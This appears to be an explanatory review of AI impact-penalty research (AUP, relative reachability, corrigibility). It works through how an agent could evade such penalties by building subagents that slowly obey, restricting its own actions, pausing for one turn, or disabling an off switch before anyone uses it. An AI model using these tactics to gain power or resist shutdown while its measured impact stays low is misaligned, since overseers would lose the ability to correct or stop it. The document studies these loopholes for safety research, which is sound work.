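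Armstrong illustrates the difference with another reward, R′, which a robot triggers only if it stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. A subagent whose program includes one extra turn on the button can cross it without triggering R′. The agent itself can't cross without a penalty, even if it intends the same pause, because the penalty is calculated as if it would pursue R′ and skip the extra turn.

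So the agent must not increase its ability to bring about R′, while the subagent only has to avoid bringing it about. Armstrong describes this as a move from attainable utility preservation to twenty billion questions, that is, from limiting what an agent can do to limiting what happens. This weakens the penalty a great deal, because designers penalize ability to stop an agent before it is in a position to do harm. The subagent can freely get into that position, and the penalty only deters it from changing the things that the auxiliary rewards measure.

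### When the penalty counts losses of ability

Now suppose the designer penalizes only decreases:

penalty = max(V(s₀) − V(s), 0)

For this case Armstrong moves the red button to the middle of the grid, 15 turns from the agent, which makes the baseline value γ¹⁵, or 0.21. The agent now incurs a penalty if it goes more than 15 turns from the red button. It can still reach the blue button without a penalty by taking the long route. It can also stay where it is and send a subagent straight there. The penalty requires only that the agent keep its ability to reach the red button, and the agent does keep it, although sending a subagent looks like another evasion.

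A small change makes the point clearer. Suppose the spare parts include no legs, so the agent has to give the subagent its own. The agent can no longer walk to the red button, and what happens to V depends on the subagent:

- If the subagent never goes to the red button, V is zero and the agent incurs a penalty of 0.21 every turn.
- If the subagent is going to reach it after 20 turns, V is 0.12 and the penalty is 0.08 at first.
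- If the subagent goes there at once and arrives within 15 turns, there is no penalty on the way. But R can be collected only once, so V drops to zero after that and the agent loses 0.21 per turn for the rest of the episode.

A penalty of 0.21 per turn adds up to about 4.1 over 20 turns, while the task reward is at most 1. So unless ω is small, an agent that would have to cripple itself does not benefit from an independent subagent.

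If the subagent is obedient, however, the agent keeps its attainable utility even without legs, because it can order the subagent onto the red button. The agent can then send the subagent straight past the red button to the blue one, as long as the subagent stays close enough to the red button to press it in time if ordered. The penalty doesn't prevent this, but nothing has been lost, because the agent can still get the red button pressed.

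This penalty still works when the agent builds a subagent, because a subagent outside the agent's control adds nothing to what the agent can achieve and so can't be used to hide a loss. The penalty also covers losses that the subagent causes. If the subagent breaks a vase, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, just as if the agent had broken it.

Naiff and Goel accept that subagents don't directly defeat reachability measures, but they point out an indirect route. Nothing stops the agent from gaining power, and a powerful enough agent can make large changes and still be able to reach other states. For example, an agent that could make an exact copy of any vase could smash every vase in the building with no penalty from undiscounted, losses-only RR. They think gains in power weaken twenty billion questions less than they weaken reachability measures, because a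 change in one of its variables counts whether or not the agent could reverse it.

### When the penalty counts both

The absolute difference is the sum of the penalties for gains and losses, because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). The agent has to avoid both, but they favour opposite kinds of subagent. It avoids the penalty for gains by building a subagent it doesn't control. If it has given away its legs, though, it needs control of the subagent to avoid the penalty for losses.

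Armstrong's solution is a subagent that obeys slowly. Suppose the agent starts eight turns from the red button and has given the subagent the only pair of legs. The subagent has to stay within eight squares of the button, ready to go there if ordered, but its program makes the trip take exactly eight turns. A subagent three squares away would wait five turns before setting off. The following table shows a subagent one square away.

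| Subagent's response to the order "press the red button" | Attainable utility | Penalty on gains | Penalty on losses | Penalty on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Obeys at once | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Waits seven turns, then obeys | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent never gives the order, so it loses nothing from the delay. Armstrong compares this to a reward that measures how much physical cash he is carrying. He could keep the amount low by spending or dropping his cash, while carrying a bank card so he could always withdraw more.

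This example has only one auxiliary reward. With a hundred, the subagent would need to respond to a hundred possible orders, helping with each just enough to match the baseline, and the orders might require it to be in different places. Armstrong concedes that this would impose many constraints, but replies that an intelligent subagent also has many more actions to choose from than a robot in a grid. Partial evasion is plausible because the penalty need not fall to zero, but it is hard to claim more without a worked example with many rewards.

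### Armstrong's verdicts

Armstrong sums up his analysis by asking whether a subagent neutralizes each kind of penalty under the two baselines:

| Kind of penalty | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | yes | no |
| Indexical, counts losses | yes | no |
| Indexical, counts gains | yes | mostly |

He then applies this to three specific measures, all with the inaction baseline:

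| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent? | Does this neutralize the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | yes | no |
| Relative reachability (RR) | yes | no |
| Attainable utility (AU) | probably | mostly |

The "no" for twenty billion questions has one small exception, since an agent might want a subagent so far away that the variables on the list don't cover it. But the agent would have the same reason to go there itself, so the subagent adds no new problem.

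RR and AU get different verdicts because RR in its original form counts only losses, while AU counts gains as well. If the designer swapped these functions, the verdicts would change. Armstrong still thinks the results undermine the spirit of AU much more than that of RR. AU was meant to limit an agent's power, and a subagent removes most of that limit. RR was meant to keep many states reachable for the agent, and a subagent doesn't get round that.

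### The conflict with the off switch

These verdicts seem to favour a penalty on losses alone. But the off-switch experiment of Krakovna and colleagues points the other way. In their test world, a switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables it first. They trained agents there with each deviation measure:

| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
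|---|---|---|
| Unreachability (UR) | leaves the switch alone | leaves the switch alone |
| RR or AU, losses only | leaves the switch alone | disables the switch |
| RR or AU, losses and gains | leaves the switch alone | leaves the switch alone |

They have no results for the stepwise baseline, because their version of inaction rollouts works only in deterministic worlds and this one isn't deterministic.

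As in Turner and colleagues' shutdown example, an agent that stays on has only gained ability compared with the inaction baseline, so a penalty that counts only losses is zero however large β is. The starting-state baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the off switch still works. Krakovna and colleagues think that agents leave the switch alone under this baseline because disabling it is irreversible.

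Under the inaction baseline, the designer therefore faces a choice:

| RR or AU penalty | Can the agent evade it with a subagent? | Does the agent leave the off switch alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Losses only | no | no |
| Losses and gains | mostly | yes |

The first column rests on a theoretical argument about an agent clever enough to write another agent's program. The second rests on results from simple trained agents in a single toy world, and Krakovna and colleagues found that the pattern didn't hold in another interruption test. A designer worried about a very capable agent should probably give more weight to the first column, but such an agent would also be the most dangerous to leave without a working off switch.

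There appear to be two ways out of the dilemma, and both bring back older problems. The first is to penalize only losses of ability, measured against the starting state. This protected the switch in the experiment and should also resist subagents in Armstrong's gridworld, where the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same. But in a world that changes on its own, it leads the agent to take the customer's sushi off the belt. The second is to use UR, which protected the switch under both baselines because it does not depend on whether the agent has gained or lost ability. However, UR gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

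The off-switch test also covers only the agent's own survival. In Armstrong's world, the task reward counts whichever robot presses the blue button. An agent with that kind of reward and an absolute penalty might build a subagent and then let itself be switched off by its operators. The agent's attainable utility would be zero, as in the baseline, and the subagent would carry on with the task. Krakovna and colleagues' agents had no spare parts and no reason to try this, since the episode ended when the switch worked.

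### Binding oneself without a subagent

Armstrong calls an extreme form of the partly obedient subagent the ultimate "sub"agent. The agent builds a larger machine around itself and stays in a box inside it. The machine is committed to obeying the agent in circumstances that will never arise, and the agent never says anything. The machine is in effect the same agent with a smaller penalty, which doesn't stop it from amassing power.

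The second robot hardly matters here. As Armstrong states the problem in general, an agent can lower an indexical penalty by restricting its own future actions, whether physically, in its program, or by closing off some later opportunity. In the gridworld, the agent might disable its ability to turn while walking. It could then walk down the short corridor itself, past the red button, without ever being able to step onto it, so a penalty on gains would stay at zero.

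That particular restriction wouldn't help against a penalty on both gains and losses, because the agent's attainable utility would drop to zero. A restriction that delays the agent works better. Armstrong gives an example in which a robot starts seven squares from a red button and eight from a blue one, and the direct path to the blue button passes within three squares of the red one. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty at a distance of n squares is

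|γⁿ − γ⁷|

With γ = 0.9, that is 0.25 at three squares. The four steps from seven squares to three add up to 0.59, so with ω = 1 the agent loses more on the approach than the 0.43 it earns at the blue button. But if it could first ensure that reaching the red button would take seven turns from anywhere on the path, its attainable utility would stay at γ⁷ and both halves of the penalty would be zero. This is the same method as the slow subagent, except that the delay is in the agent's own body.

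The same trick works under AUP's stepwise baseline. Suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for a fixed number of turns. While the block lasts, its best plan for pressing the red button is to go to the square above it, wait for the block to expire, and step down. How soon it could press the red button therefore depends on when the block expires. A step towards the blue button doesn't change that time compared with standing still, so it incurs no penalty. The robot is penalised once, when it imposes the block, and still ends up better off than if it had walked directly or taken a 46-move detour.

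#### Time-inconsistency

Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict the choices it will have later. This is normally a defect, because others can exploit the agent by repeatedly taking reward from it in exchange for restricting its future actions.

People also restrict themselves, but usually to prevent something they expect to want. A smoker throws away his cigarettes because he thinks he would otherwise smoke them. The robot would never have wanted to go to the red button, and it rules out that action only because the action affects how its penalty is calculated.

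In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong considers two explanations. One is that the stepwise baseline starts afresh every turn, so that the agent's standard of comparison keeps changing. The other is that the measure itself contains a search for the best thing the agent could do. He writes the penalty as a function

f(μ, A, sₜ, s′ₜ)

where μ is the environment, A is the set of actions available to the agent, sₜ is the actual state and s′ₜ is the baseline state. Under the starting-state and inaction baselines, nothing the agent does affects s′ₜ. If f also didn't depend on A, the penalty would be an ordinary reward function of the current state, and an agent that maximizes one of those has no reason to restrict itself. Under the stepwise baseline, s′ₜ depends on the previous state, so the penalty would be a reward function of two successive states. Such functions are common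 in reinforcement learning and cause no trouble. The changing baseline is therefore not to blame.

That leaves A. RR and AU both contain a maximum over everything the agent could do, so removing an action can change the result. If S is the action of going south, it is possible that

f(μ, A, sₜ, s′ₜ) ≠ f(μ, A without S, sₜ, s′ₜ)

and whenever the right-hand side is smaller, the agent would gain by giving up S. Twenty billion questions contains no such maximum, so an agent can't lower it this way.

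Armstrong points out that a designer could describe the same lock without changing A, by adding a state in which "go south" has the same effect as doing nothing. The agent then counts as time-consistent because A never changes. Formal time-consistency offers no protection, however, because the agent still benefits from putting itself into a state where it can't go south.

One commenter doubted whether a "free" action of this kind can exist outside the formal model, for example one in which the agent breaks its own legs. Another showed that if the model includes the action, the state has to record whether the agent has restricted itself, and the penalty then depends on that record, which the designer didn't want. Including the action therefore moves the loophole to another part of the formalism without closing it. The designer could try calculating attainable utility as if the agent always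 had its full set of actions. That might work for a lock in software, but the result would be wrong for a robot that really has broken its legs.

Self-restriction isn't always bad. A commenter on the original example noted that an agent might gain power in a narrow, specialised form to avoid the penalty for gaining it in general, and that people would often want this. A robot that can't reach the red button, for instance, is safer around it. But the button stands for AUP's auxiliary rewards, which are a small sample of everything an agent might do with its power. If the agent gives up only its ability to pursue those rewards, it can become more powerful in every other way while its measured power stays the same.

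### People and subagents

In a comment under *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Koen Holtman, who had also worked on penalties for lost options, instead traced the loophole to the no-op term in Turner's formula, Qᵢ(s, no-op). An agent can build a subagent that is slightly worse than itself at pursuing reward i and let it act. The no-op comparison then includes whatever the subagent does.

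Holtman considered deleting the term, so that the penalty would depend on Qᵢ(s, a) alone. The agent would then have a reason to stop any person nearby from becoming too good at achieving reward i, because that person's success would raise Qᵢ. The term is meant to keep the agent from being penalized for what other people do, but it also keeps the agent from being penalized for what the subagent does, because the penalty, as Holtman writes, "does not distinguish between humans and sub-agents".

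To show how hard that distinction is, he imagined that Alice and Bob have a son, Carl, who breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age, and people use a complicated set of rules to decide. Holtman found it encouraging that very simple measures work in simple worlds, but he expected complex worlds to need measures that include specific facts about the environment.

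Turner disagreed. He thought that deleting the term would stop people from actually achieving reward i if the agent could observe the whole state of the world, but might be a decent idea if the agent could observe only part. He said there was already evidence that simple measures scale to complex environments, and he called responsibility a "red herring". He thought the conceptual solution was quite simple, and he published a revised formula the same week.

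The inaction baseline settles part of this dispute, because it distinguishes people, who are present in the baseline world, from the subagent, which isn't. The penalty can therefore exclude what people would have done anyway and still count what the subagent does. But the measure of ability leaves out what a subagent could do, just as it leaves out what a person could do, so the subagent can stand next to the red button without penalty. Holtman's diagnosis still applies to that measure.

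In a later discussion, Turner distinguished between preventing ordinary side effects and stopping an AI from seeking power on a catastrophic scale. He expected that to stop power-seeking, a designer would only need to keep the AI from gaining much power for itself, without accounting for other agents' power. Holtman replied that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more parties with different goals pursue power in the same place, so he wanted models that include at least two such parties.

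The subagent problem affects even Turner's narrower goal of limiting power. In Armstrong's examples, the agent does exactly what Turner asked and gains no power for itself, because all the new power belongs to the subagent.

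## Proposed repairs for the subagent loophole

While Armstrong was writing about subagents in early 2020, Turner described a similar loophole in AUP himself and revised the formula to close it. His example has a single auxiliary reward for survival, which pays 1 point for every turn the agent is running. Turner considers this a good proxy for power, since gathering resources, avoiding deactivation and taking over the world all make an agent better able to keep running. With one auxiliary reward, the AUP penalty is

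λ · |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, no-op)| / Q_aux(s, no-op)

Suppose the operators will switch the agent off after 50 turns, and the agent can prevent this permanently only by acting now. With γ = 0.99, surviving for 50 turns is worth 39.5 points and surviving forever is worth 100, so preventing the shutdown incurs a penalty of about 1.5λ.

The agent can avoid this penalty if it also sets up a machine that monitors its behaviour and limits it to the original 50 turns only if it pursues the survival reward. The calculation of Q_aux assumes that the agent pursues survival, so the machine always intervenes and Q_aux stays at 39.5. In reality the agent pursues its task, so the machine never intervenes and the agent can gain any amount of power without a penalty. Armstrong's self-dismantling subagent works the same way.

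### Four changes to the formula

A small example shows what each of Turner's changes does. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 points per turn for honest work. It could instead spend ten turns taking over the factory, earning nothing, and then earn 1 point per turn forever. With γ = 0.99, honest work is worth a total of 50 points and the takeover is worth 90.4, so without a penalty the agent takes over.

Turner began by replacing the auxiliary reward with the agent's own task reward, R. From here on, Q and V refer to R:

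λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)| / Q(s, no-op)

His reason is what he calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture, the idea that goals different from what people want tend to end in catastrophe because the best way to pursue them is to gain power. An agent that maximizes R gains power in order to get more R. If the penalty covers exactly the agent's ability to get R, the agent has no motive to seek power. The monitoring machine no longer helps it either, because the machine could keep the penalty down only by limiting that ability.

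Turner argues that a limit on the agent's ability to get R also limits its ability to get R minus the penalty, which is what it actually maximizes, because the penalty is never negative. A subagent doesn't escape this bound. V is a maximum over everything the agent could do, including standing still, so it already includes whatever a subagent would earn for an idle agent. In Armstrong's gridworld, by contrast, the penalty depended only on the red button, so the subagent's progress towards the blue one didn't affect it.

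This version still has a serious fault, because it penalises the agent for every bit of reward it earns, however harmlessly. This happens because Q(s, a) includes the immediate reward as well as the discounted value of what comes next. In the example, a turn of honest work incurs more than half the penalty of a step towards takeover, and the agent incurs that penalty on every turn of honest work, for ever. No value of λ makes honest work the best plan, since the agent takes over when λ is below about 89.5 and does nothing when it is above that.

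Turner therefore removed the immediate reward. If F(a) is the expected value V of the state that follows action a, the penalty becomes

λ · |F(a) − F(no-op)| / Q(s, no-op)

The agent is no longer penalized for honest work, because such work leaves it exactly as able to take over as a turn of inaction would. But it can also collect any amount of reward in a single step without a penalty. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out to Turner that this is safe only if greedily maximizing R one step at a time is safe.

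The next problem is that the denominator grows with the agent's power, so the penalty shrinks when it matters most. Turner also thinks that equal gains in attainable utility can reflect very different gains in power. An agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 of the maximum by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking power away from people. And a very capable agent's attainable utility may hardly change, because even confining it to a box would barely reduce what it could eventually achieve.

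Comparing each action with a single turn of inaction makes this worse. If the operators plan to shut the agent down in five minutes, preventing it now is only slightly better for the agent than preventing it one turn later, so the penalty for preventing it is close to zero. Turner's fix is to divide by what the agent would lose if it did nothing for a turn:

λ · |F(a) − F(no-op)| / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

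If the denominator is zero because doing nothing is already the best option, the agent simply does nothing.

Finally, Turner dropped the penalty on losses. A cautious plan often reduces the agent's ability to get R, for example by using up an opportunity that comes only once, and there is no reason to discourage that. The final formula is

λ · max(F(a) − F(no-op), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

The table gives the penalty per turn in the factory example. In the last type of action, the agent hands a key to its operators, so that a takeover would need eleven turns instead of ten.

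| Penalty after | Honest work | Step towards takeover | Handing over a key | Honest work is the best plan if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the agent's own reward | 0.006λ | 0.010λ | 0.010λ | never |
| Ignoring immediate reward | 0 | 0.010λ | 0.010λ | λ is above about 414 |
| Dividing by the cost of inaction | 0 | 1.01λ | 1.00λ | λ is above about 4.2 |
| Penalizing only increases | 0 | 1.01λ | 0 | λ is above about 4.2 |

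The 1.01λ penalty in this example follows from a general rule. When an action is the best one available and earns nothing immediately, the numerator equals the denominator divided by γ (assuming inaction earns nothing either), so the penalty is always λ/γ, whether the agent is taking over a factory or walking across a room.

### Why holding the agent down should be pointless

Turner asked why an agent would build a subagent under this formula. To cancel the penalty permanently, the subagent would have to keep F(a) equal to F(no-op) for every action in every later state. It would therefore prevent the agent from ever becoming better able to earn R than if the agent had done nothing.

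Turner allowed for one exception, in which an agent might build something to smooth out slight fluctuations in attainable utility. These can occur during a harmless plan, and the penalty counts the rises but isn't reduced by the falls. Turner saw many easier ways to smooth them out than building an all-powerful subagent. But he counted the incentives to smooth out fluctuations and to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible among the main remaining problems.

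He also argued that the choice of no-op hardly mattered any more, and that even an action picked at random would work unless it systematically helped the agent get more R.

### The subagent that pauses for one turn

A forum commenter called Ofer found a counterexample to this argument, and Armstrong worked it out in a private message to Turner. In it, the subagent restrains the agent for only one turn.

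As before, the agent can stand still without a penalty once the subagent exists, so it only has to avoid the penalty while building it. Suppose building the subagent takes N turns. On each turn, the formula compares building with pausing for that turn. Pausing would delay the completion of an ordinary subagent by one turn, so building is better than pausing, and the agent incurs a penalty of about λ every turn.

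The agent therefore starts with the program, which has two rules:

- If construction finishes after N turns, restrain the agent for one turn, then maximize R.
- If construction finishes after N + 1 turns, maximize R immediately.

Either way, the subagent starts to maximize R at turn N + 1. If W is the value of having it at work, both options are worth γ^(N+1) · W at the outset. Whatever turn the agent has reached, it gains nothing by continuing instead of pausing. With N = 10, W = 100 and γ = 0.99, the figures are:

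| Subagent's program | Value if the agent keeps building | Value if it pauses once | Penalty for each turn of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start work as soon as it is finished | 90.4 | 89.5 | about λ |
| Restrain the agent for a turn if finished on time | 89.5 | 89.5 | 0 |

The agent gives up 0.9 points of task reward and saves about ten penalties of λ.

Turner's formula, taken literally, blocks the exact tie between building and pausing. If building is the agent's best plan and pausing is just as good, the denominator is zero, and the rule for that case is that the agent must do nothing. After one pause the tie is gone, and every further turn of building incurs a penalty of about λ. But this defence would fail if the agent also earned a tiny reward for each turn of building. Pausing would then be slightly worse than building, so the rule would no longer apply, and the penalty would still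 be zero because the numerator leaves out immediate reward. Turner didn't use the rule as a defence, and listed the counterexample as an unsolved problem.

The loophole is now in the definition of inaction rather than the auxiliary reward. Turner's argument shows that the agent gains nothing from a subagent that restrains it permanently, but his formula covers only one turn ahead, so restraining the agent for one turn is enough to evade the penalty.

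### The off-switch test and the objections to the revision

Turner tried the revised penalty in Correction, a small grid world with an off-switch that the agent has to disable to reach its goal. The agent disabled the switch and finished the level whenever λ was 1 or less under the earlier penalty, but only when λ was 0.125 or less under the revised one. A much smaller λ was therefore enough to make the agent accept shutdown.

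λ multiplies a different quantity in each formula, so the eightfold difference doesn't mean that the new penalty is eight times safer. Under the earlier formula, almost all of the penalty came from the final move and almost none from the switch. In any level that ends at the goal, that final move earns 1 point and incurs a penalty of about λ. Under the revised formula, finishing the level incurs no penalty, and the agent is penalized for following the best route to the goal. If each move on that route is penalized by about λ, a threshold of one eighth would fit a route with eight penalized moves.

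By the same arithmetic, an agent on a harmless errand of that length would also give up once λ passed 0.125. Correction can't reveal this, because an agent that does nothing passes the test. Krakovna made a related criticism in the discussion of Turner's proposal. She expected that an agent penalized for its ability to get its own reward would either pursue that reward at full strength or do nothing, depending on λ. She wanted a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. The revised penalty would have to produce the first outcome, and not just switch between the other two as λ changed. Turner left open whether the formula would lead to moderate behaviour in richer environments.

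Krakovna's deeper objection was that the revision gave up the purpose of impact penalties. Random auxiliary rewards cover many outcomes that people might care about, while the agent's own reward covers only its task. She imagined an AI rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory. It would incur a penalty for reading a biology textbook, since that makes it better at designing viruses. If it accidentally let a virus escape and caused a pandemic, it would incur no penalty, because its ability to design viruses wouldn't rise. She also wasn't convinced of the conjecture behind the revision, since pandemics and accidental nuclear wars don't require anyone to seize power.

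Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the underlying idea was clear. Turner had summed it up as optimizing an objective without becoming more able to optimize it, and illustrated it with a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month but will lose his job if he expands production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager may repair broken machines, make staff work longer hours or switch to a steel with fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it.

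Turner conceded that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped, and agreed that they were the wrong tool for ordinary side effects such as broken vases. He was concerned with superintelligent agents, which he expected to avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over them. For such agents he remained slightly more optimistic about penalties based on the agent's own reward, because random auxiliary rewards were vulnerable to the monitoring machine. He thought a different baseline or even a return to random rewards might help, but wasn't sure of either.

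### Separate mistakes or one general fault

Turner saw AUP's past problems as design mistakes. People kept telling him that some problem doomed the whole approach, and each one turned out to be solvable. He appealed to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Solving four problems out of four would give a 5/6 chance of solving the next. He admitted that Ofer and Armstrong's counterexample had survived all his other improvements, which he considered some evidence, but not strong evidence, that it was harder.

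Armstrong disputes the rule's assumption that each problem is a new draw from the same pool. He told Turner that the fundamental issue is self-restriction, and that a subagent is only a particularly clear example. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would give the agent no incentive to restrict itself. If Armstrong is right, the monitoring machine and the one-turn pause are two forms of the same problem, and fixing one gives little reason to expect that the other can be fixed. The pause fits his diagnosis well, since the agent arranges its own restraint in advance.

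Armstrong's broader pessimism rests partly on intuition. After years of building impact measures and trying to break them, he felt that they all failed for the same reason, which he couldn't put into words. He said he had known that subagents would be a problem for AUP long before he could show it formally. But he was surprised that he hadn't managed to break the penalty on losing power. He hoped that AUP could work for superintelligent agents but expected that it wouldn't.

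One commenter thought Armstrong's examples proved less than they seemed to, because an agent that can build a powerful subagent must already be powerful, and AUP is only meant to stop an agent from gaining power. Armstrong replied that every capable agent starts with enormous potential power, meaning all the power it could gather with its best strategy. The penalty is supposed to keep the agent from turning potential power into actual power, but the subagent does this without triggering the penalty.

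By 2021 Turner himself had become less hopeful, for reasons that had little to do with subagents. In an interview on AXRP, he imagined that designers could set an AI's permitted impact with a knob. Competition would push companies to turn the knob up a little further, and with many deciding independently, he expected one to turn it too far. An impact penalty also doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the objective its designers trained it on. Turner later added a warning to his revision that it treats reward functions as goals. He now considers this a misconception, because he thinks rewards shape a system during training but don't determine what its goals will be.

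In the interview, Turner was also still far from a better definition of inaction. He suggested that a good no-op keeps the agent able to pursue whatever objective people may later give it, but didn't think this was the whole explanation. Some worlds have no such action. For example, if an agent moves down a branching tree and can never stop or turn back, every move closes off some options. For simple worlds where the main danger is breaking things, Turner proposed a default policy that gathers as much general power as possible, and Filan suggested one that only maintains it. Turner thought Filan's version was probably better, but that both would make the agent stop a customer's sushi from leaving the conveyor belt.

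### Rules for the subagents themselves

A more direct repair is to control what kind of agent an agent may build. The idea comes from research on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. In an early example, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to an agent so that it won't resist when authorized people change its goals. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile" universes, and that the agent has an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. In a hostile universe, other forces may be strong enough to break the layer.

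An agent that protects its own safety layer may still build subagents without one. Nate Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition of corrigibility therefore requires a corrigible agent to create only corrigible agents. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to meet this requirement. The designer starts with a reward function that penalizes creating agents that aren't corrigible or that don't pass corrigibility on to the agents they create. But an agent might still prefer subagents whose goals nobody can change, so the designer lets it reject updates to its subagents as well as to itself. This removes its reason to avoid building correctable subagents. The transformation then produces a goal under which the agent behaves as it would if it could reject updates, but accepts them. In the paper's model, this doesn't reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update.

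The proof assumes a known set of actions that create agents without the property. Specifying that set is the hard part, for the same reason Armstrong found subagents hard to define. Even a subagent that accepts every correction could do a great deal of damage before anyone thought to correct it.

#### Nayebi's five ranked utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines this inheritance rule with a version of AUP. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities:

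| Rank | Utility | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for asking a person's approval before acting, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | minus any expected change in whether the off-switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | minus a version of the AUP penalty |
| 5 | Task | the ordinary task reward, between −B and B |

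Nayebi sets the gaps between the weights so that no gain in task reward can make up for a lie, an action without approval or a measurable impact. Armstrong and Levinstein's cap on the task reward has a similar aim.

The impact penalty is meant for agents that can't see the whole state of the world. Such an agent has a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. If b is its belief before a round and b′ its belief afterwards, the penalty is

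(1/k) · Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

where the k functions uᵢ give each state a score between 0 and 1, and E_b[uᵢ] is the expected score under belief b. Despite the name, nothing in this formula requires a maximum over what the agent could do. If a designer chooses scores that simply describe the world, the measure is closer to twenty billion questions than to AUP, and an agent can't lower it merely by restricting its own future actions. If the designer chooses scores for what the agent can still reach, which Nayebi also permits, that weakness returns.

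Nayebi's theorem for agents that create other agents includes an action called "spawn", defined so that every spawned agent inherits exactly the same five utilities. The theorem therefore assumes that subagents are built to be corrigible. Armstrong's robot doesn't use a spawn command. It builds its subagent through ordinary actions, such as putting a body together, writing a program and attaching legs. The theorem gives no guarantee about a machine built this way, and Nayebi doesn't discuss Armstrong's construction.

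Other parts of the scheme would still hinder the agent. It has to ask for approval before it acts, so a person could refuse to let it attach the legs. How much this helps depends on whether the person understands the request, and Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information. For example, the agent could truthfully ask permission to attach two legs to a frame without saying what the legs are for.

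The impact penalty also uses a different baseline from stepwise inaction. Nayebi defines inaction as leaving the world exactly as it is, so the penalty compares the world with its state before the round. Read literally, this definition penalizes an idle agent when its subagent changes something, which closes the loophole Armstrong exploited. But it also penalizes the agent when a customer eats her sushi, so the old incentive to interfere returns. The proof assumes that the agent can always bring the penalty to zero, which may be impossible in a world that changes by itself.

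#### How far the guarantee extends

The theorem also requires a very short-sighted agent. Behaving safely in one round has to be worth more than everything the agent could gain in later rounds, and the proof bounds those later gains by a multiple of γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Raising the safety weight can satisfy this condition only if γ is below one third, and that figure assumes that any impact incurs the maximum penalty of 1. If the smallest possible penalty is 0.01, γ has to be below about 0.005, whereas examples elsewhere in this literature often use 0.99.

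The theorem's limit on γ is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent with a higher γ might still behave well, but the theorem doesn't show that it would. For larger values of γ, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards. A single cap on the whole reward wouldn't obviously help, since it would also limit what the agent gains by behaving safely now. A low γ creates a different problem because it makes the agent short-sighted. At a γ of one third, an impact five rounds away counts for less than half a percent of an immediate one, so the agent has little reason to avoid building a subagent that waits before it acts.

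Nayebi allows for slightly wrong learned utilities and imperfect planning, but the guarantee weakens quickly because the upper bound on the probability of failure contains a factor that grows with every round. With γ = 0.3, this factor reaches about 73,000 after ten rounds, so the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny. A separate result uses a 0-to-1 measure of how far people have lost control. Over 100 rounds, the upper bound on the chance that this measure ever passes a given level is at least 99.5%, which rules out almost nothing.

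Nayebi proves that no general procedure can inspect a finished subagent and decide whether it will stay safe for an unlimited period, so inspection is not a complete substitute if inheritance fails. For example, an agent might run a computer program and do something catastrophic if the program ever stops. An inspector would have to decide whether the program stops to know whether the agent is safe. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed that no method can solve it for every program.

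The check becomes feasible over a fixed number of steps, H. The inspector simulates the agent in its environment for H steps, repeats this enough times to estimate how often something goes wrong, and approves the agent if the estimate is low. Nayebi shows that this takes a manageable amount of computation and need not reveal the agent's code. The check has the same limitation as an inaction rollout of fixed length, because a subagent programmed to behave well until step H + 1 would pass.

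## Lowering measured impact through preparation, the yardstick, other people or the world model

An agent can lower its measured impact without a second machine. It can prepare for a high-impact act, inflate the unit of impact, work through people, or distort its own predictions. Turner described several of these tactics in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post on his website TurnTrout that first proposed AUP.

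In that version, the agent has a main utility function, u_A, which scores each possible course of events between 0 and 1. It plans over a long period called an epoch, for example 100 years, and its score for a plan is

u_A − Σ penalty(action) / (N · ImpactUnit)

The penalty for an action is a weighted average of the changes in attainable utility. ImpactUnit is the penalty for a small reference action, and N is the number of these units the agent may use. Since u_A can't exceed 1 and doing nothing never scores below 0, the agent never takes an action with a scaled penalty above 1. Turner therefore bans an action by giving it a penalty of 1.01. As with other stepwise penalties, undoing an effect afterwards doesn't help the agent.

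### Disabling the switch before anyone wants to use it

Suppose a plan scores well on u_A but would provoke a drastic reaction from people. The penalty includes that reaction because the agent simulates the consequences of each action. The agent can accept the penalty or first act to prevent the reaction. Turner calls the second option ex ante offsetting, meaning offsetting before the act.

One of Turner's small test worlds can illustrate this. An agent moves along three squares, and a person nearby can switch it off. There are three auxiliary functions, one for being in each square, and once the agent is off it can attain none of them. N is 1 and ImpactUnit is 0.5. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is 0.1% if the agent stays idle, but the person will certainly switch it off after seeing it do something alarming. Counting only the part of the penalty that comes from shutdown, the figures are:

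| Action | Attainable utility after it | Attainable utility after doing nothing | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming act, switch working | 0 | 0.999 | 1.998 |
| Disabling the switch beforehand | 1 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| Alarming act, switch disabled | 1 | 1 | 0 |

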